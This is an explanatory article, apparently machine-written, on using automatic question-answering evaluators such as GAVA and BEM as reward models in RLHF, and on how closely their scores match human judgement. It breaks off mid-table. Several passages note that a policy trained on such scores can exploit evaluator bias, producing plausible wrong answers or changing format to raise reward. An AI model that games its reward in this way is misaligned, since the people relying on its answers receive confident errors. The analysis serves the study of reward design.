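# Automatic question-answering evaluators as reward models, and how well their preferences match people's

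## What an answer evaluator is and how it can serve as a reward

An automatic question-answering evaluator is a program or trained model that scores an answer to a question, usually by comparing it with a reference answer that someone has already accepted as correct. Researchers built these evaluators to mark test sets too large to mark by hand, but they may also be useful in training. Much of chatbots' behaviour comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

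People's verdicts are slow and expensive to collect. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) puts the cost of a human preference label (one person's verdict on which of two answers is better) at about a dollar or more, and that of a verdict from a strong language model at under a cent. *Learning Answer Generation using Supervision from Automatic Question Answering Evaluators* (Gabburo, Garg and colleagues, 2023) raised the possibility of replacing people's verdicts with scores from GAVA, an evaluator that reads a question, an answer and several reference answers together. Whether this works depends on how closely the scores match human judgement, and on whether they still do after a model has been trained to raise them.

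### Four kinds of evaluator

One question in SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, is "Did Tesla graduate from the university?" The reference answer is "no", and a system answers "He never graduated from the university". This pair of answers comes from *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022), which collects cases where the usual scores are wrong.

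Exact match gives 1 if the candidate answer appears on the list of references and 0 if it does not. Here it gives 0. Token overlap is more forgiving. It splits both answers into tokens (roughly, words) and computes

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|t(a)\cap t(c)|}{|t(a)|+|t(c)|},$$

where $t(a)$ stands for the tokens of the reference and $t(c)$ for those of the candidate. With several references, the best score counts. "No" shares nothing with the system's sentence, so $F_1$ is also 0, for a correct answer. The opposite error happens too. Another question asks what people believe about the relationship between NP and co-NP, two classes of computational problem. The reference reads "NP is not equal to co-NP" and the candidate "P is not equal to NP". Five tokens out of six coincide, which makes $F_1$ about 0.83 for an answer that is wrong.

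Learned evaluators replace the counting with a classifier. Bulian and colleagues gathered more than 23,000 ratings of whether a candidate could stand in for the reference without losing anything important or adding anything misleading. They then trained BERT, a small language model, to predict those ratings. The resulting evaluator, BEM, takes the question, the reference and the candidate, and outputs a probability that the two answers are equivalent. It includes the question because equivalence can depend on it. For example, "secondary school" can replace "secondary school teachers" only because the question already asked about teachers. Raters readily accept the Tesla pair as equivalent, so BEM is trained to give such a pair a score of 1. On test pairs, BEM agreed with the raters 89.7% of the time, against 82.9% for $F_1$ with its best cut-off.

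More recent evaluators of this type are trained on far more data. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes one trained on a million triplets of question, candidate answer and reference answer. On ARC, a set of school science questions, it graded the answers of the Gemma-3 and Falcon-3 models with over 98% accuracy. On the much harder GPQA, its accuracy was between 90% and 97%.

An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to grade answers. Given the Tesla question, the reference and the candidate, it should return "correct". It can also grade without a reference. In a widely used prompt that Lambert reproduces, the judge compares two answers for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, then gives a verdict of A, B or tie. Accuracy is only one of the six criteria, so a judge with this prompt is rather different from BEM.

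*Revisiting NLI* (2025) sorts the field in much the same way, into lexical metrics, neural semantic metrics and LLM judges. The choice between them matters more as answers get longer. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) found that InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, scored nearly 60% higher when its answers were marked by hand than when they were marked by string matching. More than half of the string-matching failures were answers that meant the same as the reference. Learned evaluators were a reasonable substitute for hand marking in some circumstances, but not for the long answers that large language models write, which are the answers RLHF has to score.

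### RLHF step by step

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) described the procedure in a form similar to today's. A language model, nowadays one already trained to follow instructions, writes several answers to each prompt $x$, and people pick the best. Ziegler and colleagues showed their labellers four answers at a time, though pairs are now usual. They asked for comparisons because people struggled to give consistent absolute scores.

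Next comes the reward model. The standard recipe uses the Bradley-Terry model of choice, which assumes that each answer has a hidden score $r$ and that the chance of a person preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

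A gap of zero means a coin toss, and a gap of 2 means an 88% chance. Writing $y_c$ for the answer that the person chose and $y_r$ for the one they rejected, training adjusts the reward model to reduce the average of

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

over all labelled pairs. If the model already puts the chosen answer 2 points ahead, the loss is 0.13. If it has them the wrong way round by 2 points, the loss is 2.13. Adding a constant to every score changes nothing, so the reward model learns which answers are better than which, and has no fixed idea of "good".

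In the last step reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, now called the policy and written $\pi$, to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this step. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from it. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

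$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when $P$ and $Q$ are identical and grows when $P$ puts weight on things that $Q$ considers unlikely. An answer whose probability rises from 0.05 under $Q$ to 0.5 under $P$ contributes $0.5 \times \log 10$, or about 1.15. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily such changes are penalised. Ziegler and colleagues use the penalty to keep the policy's answers varied and to keep them within the range where the reward model's scores are valid. The second reason applies fully to an evaluator, since a policy that changes enough can find bad text that scores well (over-optimisation).

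Ziegler and colleagues used an algorithm called PPO, which in its usual form trains an additional model to predict how much reward to expect. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without that model. As the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lays it out, the policy writes a group of $G$ answers to one prompt, each answer gets a reward $r_i$, and the algorithm computes an advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar{r}}{s},$$

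where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward in the group and $s$ is the standard deviation of those rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose an evaluator gives four answers 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3. The mean is 0.6, the standard deviation 0.21, and the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Multiply all four scores by ten, or add five to each, and the advantages stay the same. An evaluator that is too strict or too lenient across the board therefore does no harm under GRPO. One that puts the answers to a single question in the wrong order does, and one that gives them all the same score teaches nothing.

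GRPO normally keeps the KL penalty, though some recent work drops it. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) drops it when training on mathematics, where a rule-based program checks each result. Dropping the penalty is probably safer with a rule-based check than with a learned score.

### Two places where an evaluator can enter

One can use the evaluator's score directly as $r(x,y)$, without collecting pairs or fitting a reward model. But an evaluator that works by comparison needs a reference answer for every training question, and it has to score every answer the policy writes. Ziegler and colleagues' runs used two million such answers, which is one reason to want a small evaluator.

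The other route keeps the RLHF pipeline and replaces only the human labellers with the evaluator. The evaluator scores two answers to the same question, the higher-scoring one becomes $y_c$, and a Bradley-Terry reward model is trained on the resulting pairs. Only the questions in the labelled set need reference answers, because the trained reward model can score answers without them. However, each pair records only which answer scored higher, not by how much, and the reward model adds its own errors to the evaluator's.

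Ziegler and colleagues tried both routes with one scorer, a classifier trained to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews. They used it to reward a model for continuing passages of fiction in a positive tone. In some runs, the classifier's score was the reward. In others, they labelled whichever continuation the classifier scored higher as the preferred one, and trained a reward model on those labels. With 20,000 to 60,000 labels, the learned reward model raised the classifier's score nearly as much as using the score directly, so little is lost by learning a reward model when the labeller is perfectly consistent.

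In 77% of cases, human judges preferred a model trained on only 5,000 human comparisons to the model trained on the classifier. The classifier had learned how satisfied customers write, which is not quite what people mean by a positive turn in a story. Neither route corrects this mismatch.

### What the swap gains and what it gives up

Gehrmann (2025) argues in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that evaluation metrics and reward models do the same job: both take generated text and output a score for its quality. By his count, citations between the two fields make up fewer than 10% of the total. On this view, an answer evaluator is already a reward model, though not necessarily a good one.

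Cost is the obvious argument in its favour, and speed comes close behind. Lambert describes a typical contract for human preference data as running for six weeks with weekly deliveries, while an evaluator can score an answer moments after the policy has written it. Consistency is the more interesting argument. When Ziegler and his co-authors each chose the best of four texts, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. They agreed with their hired labellers on only 38% of sentiment choices and 46% of summaries. A fixed scoring model gives the same text the same score every time. (LLM judges are less tidy: their verdicts can vary between runs and can depend on which answer comes first.)

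An evaluator can also have a stated criterion, which seems to help people as much as machines. Bulian and colleagues asked raters a narrow question about equivalence, and two ratings of the same example agreed 92% of the time. A yes-or-no question leaves less room for disagreement than a choice among four, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the vagueness of "best" probably explains part of the gap.

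The main drawback of replacing human raters with an automatic evaluator is systematic error. Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, treat human ratings as unbiased but noisy and metrics as biased but consistent. Human ratings favored the worse of two translation systems in 6.5% of comparisons, entirely because of noise. BERTScore, a metric that compares texts by meaning, did so in 10.2%, with bias accounting for 8.6 percentage points. The gap was much wider for summaries, with error rates of 6.7% for people and 29.6% for the word-overlap metric ROUGE. More data averages out noise but does not reduce bias. Lambert draws the same contrast for training data, calling human labels "high-noise and low-bias" and synthetic ones "low-noise and high-bias". In reinforcement learning, a large bias outweighs the benefit of less noise, because the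 same flaw is present at every step and the policy can learn to exploit it.

People are unbiased here only by definition, because Wei and Jia define true quality as the average of infinitely many human ratings. But real labellers take shortcuts. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some of theirs judged a summary's accuracy by checking whether it copied sentences from the article, and the models trained on their judgments learned to copy.

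### Correct answers and preferred answers

An evaluator with a reference answer usually measures correctness, while a human preference label records which answer somebody would rather have, and the two can easily differ. "No" is a correct answer to the Tesla question, yet many readers would prefer one explaining that he enrolled at the polytechnic in Graz and never received grades for his last semester. An evaluator that checks only for correctness should score both as right, which would leave GRPO no reward difference between them to learn from. A reader who doesn't check might well prefer a fluent paragraph with an invented graduation date to a bare "no". Gehrmann cites studies in which reward models favoured confident-sounding answers, longer answers, and style over content.

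Lambert points out that the chosen answer in preference data is often incorrect. It only has to be better than the alternative, and both may be wrong. So when an evaluator disagrees with a human label, the evaluator may be right, and for factual questions such disagreement might even be desirable. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) treats preference and correctness decisions separately.

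Checking against a reference can also miss false details. In a small experiment, Bulian and colleagues found that BEM generally accepts answers that are more specific than the reference, such as those that add a middle name or a more precise date, which a generative model may have made up.

### Three measures of agreement

Suppose several systems answer the same questions, and every answer gets a human rating and an evaluator's score. System-level correlation is the correlation between the systems' average ratings and their average scores, each taken over all the questions. It shows whether the evaluator would rank whole systems as people do.

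Answer-level correlation works with single answers. One version pools all $n \times m$ of them. Another, which *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) uses, computes a correlation across the systems for each question and averages the results:

$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} C(X_i, Y_i),$$

where $X_i$ holds the human ratings for question $i$, $Y_i$ the evaluator's scores, and $C$ is a correlation coefficient such as Pearson's.

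Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs of answers to the same question in which the evaluator prefers the answer that people prefer. In machine translation, *GEMBA-MQM* (2023) applies the term to pairs of systems, as a system-level measure. Here it always refers to pairs of answers.

The measures can disagree badly. Take three systems, A, B and C, and three questions.

| Question | Human ratings of A, B, C | Evaluator's scores for A, B, C | Pairs in the right order |
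|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 5, 6 | 6, 5, 4 | 0 of 3 |
| 2 | 4, 5, 6 | 6, 5, 4 | 0 of 3 |
| 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 0, 5, 10 | 3 of 3 |
| Average or total | 4, 5, 6 | 4, 5, 6 | 3 of 9 |

The averages match exactly, but only because of one lopsided question, so system-level correlation is 1. Pairwise accuracy is 33%, which is worse than chance. Answer-level correlation is +0.33 if the nine answers are pooled and −0.33 if it is averaged over questions, so the term "answer-level correlation" is ambiguous.

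Suppose a policy answers each question in the style of A, B or C, with the evaluator's scores as the reward. The GRPO advantages for A, B and C are +1.22, 0 and −1.22 on questions 1 and 2, and −1.22, 0 and +1.22 on question 3. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of the wide margin on question 3, so two of the three questions push the policy towards the style that people like least. Lambert notes that some variants of GRPO omit this division. The margin would then count, and in this example the rewards would favour C overall.

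The numbers in the table are artificial, but the gap between the measures also appears in real data. *CUS-QA* (2025), a dataset of questions that call for local knowledge, reports system-level correlations with human judgement above 0.85 for simple string-overlap metrics on text questions, and above 0.95 in most conditions for Llama 3.3 70B as a judge. On single answers, the correlations for LLM judges were about 0.6 to 0.8. That is good enough for a leaderboard, because errors on individual answers tend to cancel in the average, but in reinforcement learning each error feeds into an update of the policy.

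## GAVA: training an answer generator on an evaluator's scores

GAVA extends AVA, an earlier evaluator that Vu and Moschitti (2021) built at Amazon Alexa to mark answers written as full sentences. Scoring such answers by word overlap with a reference can rank a wrong answer above a correct one. The paper *AVA* gives the question "What percentage of water in the body?", with the reference "The percentage of water in the body is 60%". The correct answer "Most of the human body is water, with an average of roughly 60%" has a token-overlap score of 0.55, while the wrong answer "The percentage of water in the body is variable" scores 0.89.

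Vu and Moschitti fine-tuned RoBERTa-Base, a small language model, to judge whether a candidate answer is correct, given the question and one reference answer. They built the training data from answer-selection datasets, where people have already marked many candidate sentences for each question as right or wrong. Any two right answers to the same question make a positive example, with one serving as the reference, and a right answer paired with a wrong one makes a negative example. This produced 533,659 training examples from only 245 questions, and nobody had to write an answer or say which of two was better.

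On single answers, AVA reached an F1 of 0.747. F1 here combines precision and recall in identifying correct answers, and doesn't measure word overlap. A version given the question and answer but no reference reached 0.671, and one given the reference and answer but no question reached 0.625. AVA also ranked whole systems well when they differed a lot in quality. On TREC-QA, a set of factual questions, it put six systems in the same order as the human labels did. It did worse with eight industrial systems of similar quality, where its top-ranked system came fourth in the human ranking.

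Another of Vu and Moschitti's experiments is closer to what happens in training. For each of 100 questions, AVA used the reference to pick the best of about 10,000 sentences from the web. Its pick was correct 66% of the time, compared with 25% for a ranking model they had trained on the same questions. Some of AVA's errors may have come from questions with no correct sentence to find. But taking the highest score out of thousands also favours sentences that AVA overrates, and reinforcement learning searches for high scores in much the same way.

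### Several references, some of them wrong

Comparing an answer to a single reference doesn't work well when a question has many good answers, such as "Tell me a winner of the US Open?". GAVA therefore takes up to five references at once as input, each preceded by a label marking it correct or incorrect. It uses DeBERTaV3-Large, a larger model than the one in the original AVA.

The incorrect references are the more unusual idea. *SQUARE* (Gabburo, Garg and colleagues, 2023) explains it with a question about which Dwayne Johnson films came out in 2017. A correct reference that mentions only *Baywatch* gives no reason to prefer "The Fate of the Furious and Baywatch" to "Baywatch and Jungle Cruise", but an incorrect reference stating that *Jungle Cruise* came out in 2021 does. The paper's evaluator, SQuArE, has the same design as GAVA and the same correlations with people's judgments of generated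 answers, so its tests are informative about GAVA too.

Gabburo and colleagues compared GAVA with an AVA built on the same DeBERTa model. They measured how well each evaluator's scores for individual answers correlated with human marks, both for sentences extracted from documents and for answers a model had written.

| Answers | AVA | GAVA |
|---|---|---|
| WikiQA, extracted | 0.632 | 0.676 |
| TREC-QA, extracted | 0.797 | 0.842 |
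| WikiQA, generated | 0.678 | 0.690 |
| TREC-QA, generated | 0.647 | 0.671 |

The extra references help in every row, but least with generated answers, which are the kind a policy produces. A correlation of 0.69 means the scores account for a little under half of the variation in the human marks.

The references may also matter less than expected. In the SQuArE tests, an evaluator given no reference reached a correlation of 0.667 on the generated WikiQA answers, compared to 0.678 with one reference and 0.690 with five. Most of the agreement on that dataset therefore comes from the question and answer alone, presumably from how plausible the answer looks. That is a weakness in a reward model, because a language model can easily learn to write plausible wrong answers.

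### Three ways to train on the score

Gabburo and colleagues wanted to improve an answer generator built on T5-Large. It takes a question and five candidate sentences from a search, and writes one complete answer. They started with a version already trained to imitate the sentence that a ranking model ranked highest, and tried three ways of improving it with GAVA.

Static data augmentation adds some of the generator's own answers to the training data once, before training. The generator samples several answers to each training question, GAVA scores them, and those scoring at least 0.9 become additional answers to imitate. Training then proceeds as usual.

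Dynamic data augmentation repeats the filtering at every epoch (a full pass through the training data), using the latest version of the generator. It also uses GAVA to rank the surviving answers together with the candidate sentences and the original target answer. The top answer becomes the one to imitate, and the next five become the input, so a generated answer replaces the original target if it ranks first.

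Loss weighting adds no answers. For each training question, the generator writes an answer $g$, GAVA gives it a score $s$ between 0 and 1, and the usual loss on the target answer $t$ is multiplied by one minus that score:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-s)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}}(t).$$

A question gets a weight of 0.1 if the generator's answer scores 0.9, and 0.8 if the answer scores 0.2. Training therefore concentrates on questions that the generator still answers badly.

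The paper's introduction describes the opposite, with the generator learning more from examples whose answers score highly. The confusion probably comes from an earlier method, from 2022, which Gabburo (2025) also describes in his doctoral thesis, *Loss and Reward Functions for Generative Question Answering Systems*. That method weights each example by the score of its target answer, because a higher score means that the target deserves more trust. The 2023 formula instead uses the score of the generator's own attempt, so a high score means that there is little left to learn.

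The thesis repeats both descriptions, but its worked example follows the formula. For a question about the 2022 World Cup, an answer scoring 0.65 gets a weight of 0.35 and one scoring 0.92 gets 0.08. The lower-scoring answer, which Gabburo labels "bad", is "Argentina won the World Cup." That answer is correct, and the "good" one only adds that Argentina beat France in the final, so a score used this way measures more than correctness.

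### Why none of the three is reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning makes the policy more or less likely to repeat each of its own answers, depending on the reward that answer earned. With loss weighting, the training step always leads towards the target $t$, and the generator's answer affects only the size of that step. If the generator writes an excellent answer that differs from $t$, the step towards $t$ gets smaller, but training doesn't make that answer more likely.

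Filtering comes closer. The basic policy-gradient method follows the gradient of the expected reward, which one can write as

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

If the reward is 1 for answers that score at least 0.9 and 0 for all others, the rejected answers drop out, and the right-hand side only makes the accepted ones more likely, as ordinary training on them does. Static filtering thus resembles one round of reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward. The generator samples answers, GAVA scores them, and training reinforces the ones that pass. The resemblance is closest at the first training step, because after that the generator changes while its training answers still come from the old version. Dynamic filtering draws new answers at every epoch, so it is more like several rounds.

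Static filtering still differs from GRPO in important ways. Suppose four answers to a question score 0.95, 0.92, 0.60 and 0.30. Static filtering keeps the first two, treats them as equally good, and ignores the others. GRPO would assign the four answers advantages of 0.97, 0.86, −0.35 and −1.48, so the strongest single push would be away from the worst answer, whereas filtering never trains the generator against an answer. Static filtering also keeps the original answers in the training set, which keeps the generator's output close to them.

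Filtering is therefore gentler than full reinforcement learning, and probably harder to exploit. But if the evaluator scores every answer too high by the same amount, GRPO is unaffected, while a fixed threshold of 0.9 lets more wrong answers through. Good results with filtering are encouraging for GAVA as a reward, but they don't test it in that role.

### Results with human raters

Gabburo and colleagues hired raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork site, and collected five ratings for each answer. Raters needed an approval rate above 95% and more than 500 approved tasks. They saw the question, the generated answer and a correct reference, and judged whether the answer was correct. Their ratings are not human preference labels in the RLHF sense, because raters did not compare answers with each other.

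The experiments used three datasets. WQA has about 150,000 questions with answers from the web, labeled by professional annotators. MS-MARCO consists of Bing search queries, and the raters judged answers to 1,000 of them. IQAD has about 10,000 questions that people asked Alexa. Because IQAD is internal to Amazon, its results appear only as changes from the starting model.

| Method | WQA: people | WQA: GAVA | MS-MARCO: people | MS-MARCO: GAVA | IQAD: people | IQAD: GAVA |
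|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.655 | 0.409 | 0.775 | 0.770 | – | – |
| Static filtering | 0.868 | 0.498 | 0.877 | 0.869 | +8.55% | −1.48% |
| Dynamic filtering | 0.769 | 0.439 | 0.843 | 0.855 | +9.85% | +0.54% |
| Loss weighting | 0.796 | 0.527 | 0.794 | 0.784 | +8.81% | +0.51% |

The "people" columns give the share of answers that raters judged correct, and the "GAVA" columns give the average GAVA score. When people judged the answers, every method beat the starting model on every dataset. Static filtering raised the share of correct answers by 21.3 percentage points on WQA and 10.2 on MS-MARCO. The MS-MARCO result is in one way more impressive, because GAVA had learned from WQA's labels and MS-MARCO has no human labels for individual sentences.

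It is less clear how much of the gain is due to GAVA. The starting model had been trained on MS-MARCO, and the new methods trained it further on each dataset in turn, so some of the improvement on WQA could come from training on WQA questions. Testing a generator with the same extra training but no GAVA scores would separate the two effects, but the main comparison doesn't include one.

The choice of threshold gives cleaner evidence, since only the strictness of the filter changes. On MS-MARCO, Gabburo and colleagues tried three values.

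| Threshold | People | GAVA | Answers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.846 | 0.857 | 91,348 |
| 0.7 | 0.861 | 0.864 | 84,272 |
| 0.9 | 0.877 | 0.869 | 69,557 |

A stricter filter left fewer training examples but produced a better generator. With 1,000 questions, each human figure has a standard error of about one percentage point, so neither step between thresholds is strong evidence alone. The full difference of 3.1 points is about twice its standard error, which is decent evidence that higher-scoring answers are better to learn from. The table also suggests that GAVA's scores cluster near the top, since about three-quarters of the answers that pass at 0.5 also pass at 0.9. Reinforcement learning would have to rely on the small score differences among those answers.

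The generators still made some errors after training. Asked for the population of Albany, Minnesota, one trained with dynamic filtering wrote that it "was 2,662 at the 2010 census". It took the number from its source text but made up the year, since the source gave the number as a 2017 estimate.

### Whether the scores followed the ratings

The four systems form six pairs on each dataset. GAVA's average scores and the human ratings order all six pairs the same way on MS-MARCO, and five of the six on WQA. The exception is static filtering versus loss weighting, where people found static filtering better by 7.2 points but GAVA scored loss weighting higher.

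On IQAD, GAVA and people also agree on five of six, but the exception is more serious. Static filtering made the generator 8.55% more accurate according to people but lowered its GAVA score by 1.48%. Someone who saw only the GAVA scores would have rejected the training as harmful, even though it improved the generator.

In the text, loss weighting has the highest accuracy on IQAD, a gain of 9.85%, but the table lists that gain for dynamic filtering and 8.81% for loss weighting. The thesis contains the same contradiction. If the two accuracy figures are swapped in the table, the agreement on IQAD drops to four of six pairs.

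Counting pairs ignores the size of the differences, but system-level correlation takes it into account. Computed from the four systems in the results table, this correlation is 0.98 on MS-MARCO, 0.79 on WQA and about 0.01 on IQAD. Four systems are too few for a reliable estimate, but the correlation varies widely between datasets.

Gabburo and colleagues highlight a correlation of 0.979 on MS-MARCO, the dataset where agreement was perfect. BLEU, a word-overlap metric, reached 0.679 on the same systems. The 0.979 figure is based on six systems: the starting model, static filtering at the three thresholds, dynamic filtering and loss weighting. All six are versions of one T5 generator, and five were trained using GAVA. For each system, the researchers also kept the checkpoint with the highest GAVA score on held-out questions.

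This makes the correlation of 0.979 hard to interpret as a measure of how well GAVA judges answers. If training with GAVA works, it will tend to raise both the score and the true accuracy, and more effective variants will raise both further. A high correlation then shows that the training worked on this dataset, but not that GAVA could rank generators that differ in other ways.

The SQuArE paper contains a better test because its generators had not been trained on the evaluator's scores. Gabburo and colleagues reported results for six generators, built with older methods that used either human-written answers or a ranking model's scores. The system-level correlation between SQuArE's scores and accuracy as judged by people was 0.862 on TREC-QA, 0.425 on WikiQA and only 0.238 on MS-MARCO.

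On MS-MARCO, SQuArE and the human ratings rank only 8 of 15 system pairs the same way, about what chance would produce. The generator that people rated best came fourth by SQuArE's scores, and the one SQuArE scored highest came fourth in the human ratings. The six generators' human accuracies run from 0.878 to 0.958, a spread not much narrower than in the GAVA experiment, so the similarity of the systems explains only a little of the drop from 0.979. On WikiQA, human accuracy varied by less than five points, while SQuArE's average score ranged from 0.306 to 0.609. SQuArE's scores evidently depended on something other than correctness, perhaps style.

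SQuArE's accuracy also depends on the type of answer. On the short answers that Bulian and colleagues used to train BEM, SQuArE was right 57.2% of the time, against 89.7% for BEM. After further training on that data, SQuArE reached 90.8%. Some of the initial failure came from having only one reference per question, but an evaluator trained on full sentences can't be relied on for answers in another format. This matters in reinforcement learning because a policy can change the format of its answers whenever doing so raises the reward.

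### The proposed experiment and what followed

Gabburo and colleagues end their GAVA paper by proposing to investigate how an evaluator's preferences align with human ones when larger language models are trained by reinforcement learning, which "would involve using GAVA as the RLHF reward model".

The paper's results leave the first part of that plan largely open. People rated the answers for correctness, and the answer-level correlations pool answers to different questions. An evaluator can do well on a pooled measure partly by giving higher scores to answers to easy questions. A reward model for RLHF must predict which of two answers to the *same* question people would prefer, and the paper reports no pairwise accuracy for such comparisons.

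The GAVA paper acknowledges that bias in the evaluator can affect the generator trained on it, and that the evaluator's correlation with human marks is imperfect. It recommends human evaluation for safety-critical uses. It also notes that training needs large GPUs and that all its data is in English. The SQuArE paper calls evaluation of new questions without any references "a challenging open problem", so reinforcement learning on GAVA's scores would be limited to questions for which somebody has already collected reference answers.

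The group had not published the proposed experiment by April 2025, judging by the publications listed in Gabburo's thesis. SQuArE, which followed in September 2023, is a study of evaluation without reinforcement learning. The thesis calls the three training methods "reward functions", but the methods and results are the same, presented under SQuArE's name instead of GAVA's. Gabburo again leaves reinforcement learning to future work. Liang, Li and colleagues, from another group, later ran a closely related experiment, using a small trained evaluator called PrefBERT as the reward in GRPO.

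## How often automatic scores agree with human judges

Evaluators' agreement with people depends largely on what people have to judge. Agreement is high when people check a short answer against a reference, and much lower when they choose between two long answers. In GAVA's task, which lies between these two, people marked full-sentence answers right or wrong, and GAVA's scores correlated with their marks at 0.67 to 0.84.

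### Short answers, right or wrong

People need rules even to mark short answers. Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024), in *PEDANTS*, took theirs from quiz competitions, whose organisers have decades of practice in ruling on contested answers. They examined 200 answers on which BEM and human raters disagreed, and looked for quiz rules that explained the disagreements. They settled on seven:

- Accept widely known aliases.
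- Require exact dates and numbers, unless the question asks for an approximation.
- Accept an answer with less detail than the reference if it has the essential information.
- Accept additional detail that contradicts neither the question nor the reference.
- Go by meaning, since shared words don't make two answers equivalent.
- Reject irrelevant or inaccurate answers.
- Accept correct answers that are missing from the reference list.

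Two of their examples show why token overlap can't apply such rules. One question asks who the US president is in 2023, with "Joe Biden" as the reference and "Joseph Biden" as the candidate. Each has two tokens and they share one, so $F_1 = 2 \times 1/(2+2) = 0.5$. The other asks when Biden became president, with "Jan 20, 2021" as the reference and "2021" as the candidate, which gives $F_1 = 2 \times 1/(3+1) = 0.5$. Under the rules, the name is correct because it is an alias and the date is wrong because it is inexact, but any cut-off on $F_1$ accepts both or rejects both. Rejecting the date is a convention, and plenty of people would accept "2021". An evaluator can match human verdicts on such cases only if it follows the same convention as the human markers.

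Li and colleagues built a small evaluator, also called PEDANTS, around the rules. One classifier predicts the type of question (who, when, how and so on), another predicts which rules apply, and a third combines these predictions with the token overlap to decide whether the answer is correct. It can therefore learn to require more overlap for a date than for a name. The whole evaluator takes up 5 MB.

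To test it, Li and colleagues had language models answer questions from six datasets and kept the 42,090 answers that did not exactly match a reference. Crowdworkers marked these answers using the seven rules. Each of 6,626 answers was marked by two of them, who disagreed 12.1% of the time. This gives a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement of 88% is quite high, given that the exact matches, which are easy to mark, had already been removed.

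Two more test sets include human judgments. MOCHA, a 2020 reading-comprehension dataset, has answers that people rated from 1 to 5, and Li and colleagues counted those rated 4 or above as correct. The other set has 504 contested answers from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*.

Exact match, token $F_1$ and BERTScore agreed with people between 25% and 90% of the time, depending on the dataset. GPT-4 was the most reliable judge overall. PEDANTS and a version of BEM built on RoBERTa were also fairly stable, with PEDANTS better on short answers and BEM on longer ones. Prometheus 2, an open model, was trained specifically to evaluate long texts but still marked "No." wrong when the reference was "No".

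PEDANTS scored 10,000 answers in one minute and BEM in five, while GPT-4 took 140 minutes and cost $120. At that price, using GPT-4 to score the two million answers in one of Ziegler and colleagues' training runs would have cost $24,000. Prices have fallen since, but small evaluators are still faster.

Li and colleagues also read 63 errors made by each method. For exact match, 56 of the 63 were correct answers marked wrong. BERTScore and BEM tended to accept wrong answers, such as "king" for "queen" or "left" for "right", because words with related meanings have similar representations in these models. GPT-4 accepted "2018" for "March 25, 2018". PEDANTS failed to match "chilly" with "cold", and often failed to match "Feb, 2018" with "02/2018". Each evaluator's errors follow a pattern, which matters a great deal when the evaluator is used to train a policy.

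Sometimes the reference answer is incomplete. A *Jeopardy!* clue asked for the third-largest planet, and the expected answer was "Neptune". The judges first ruled "Uranus" wrong, then reversed themselves because Neptune has the greater mass but Uranus has the greater diameter. An evaluator that only compares the answer with the reference could not have detected this ambiguity.

Recent LLM judges do well at marking answers against a reference. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents' memory, the judge Qwen3-32B reached the same verdict as human markers on 92.67% of 300 answers. The judge and the human markers both had the question and a reference answer.

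### Long answers and human preferences

A long answer seldom has a single correct version, so researchers usually ask people which of two answers they prefer. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, hired 13 experts in seven fields, including biology, economics and law. The questions came from two Reddit forums, Explain Like I'm Five and AskHistorians. Some comparisons paired a popular human answer with one by GPT-3, and others paired two human answers with different numbers of upvotes. The experts spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question and wrote a paragraph explaining their choice. They made 260 judgements on 140 pairs.

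Xu and colleagues measured agreement between experts in the four fields that had more than one. They used Fleiss' kappa, which, like alpha, corrects for chance. Kappa was 0.40 in economics, 0.50 in physics, 0.52 in biology and 0.65 in history. If both options are equally popular, a kappa of 0.40 means that two experts agree on 70% of pairs, and 0.65 means about 82%.

Xu and colleagues then tested twelve automatic metrics on the expert pairs and on crowdworkers' preferences from two earlier projects. These were WebGPT, an OpenAI system that searched the web and wrote answers with sources, and the 2021 study *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*. The table gives pairwise accuracy for most of the metrics.

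| Evaluator | Experts | WebGPT: human v. model | WebGPT: model v. model | Hurdles: human v. model | Hurdles: model v. model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer the longer answer | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
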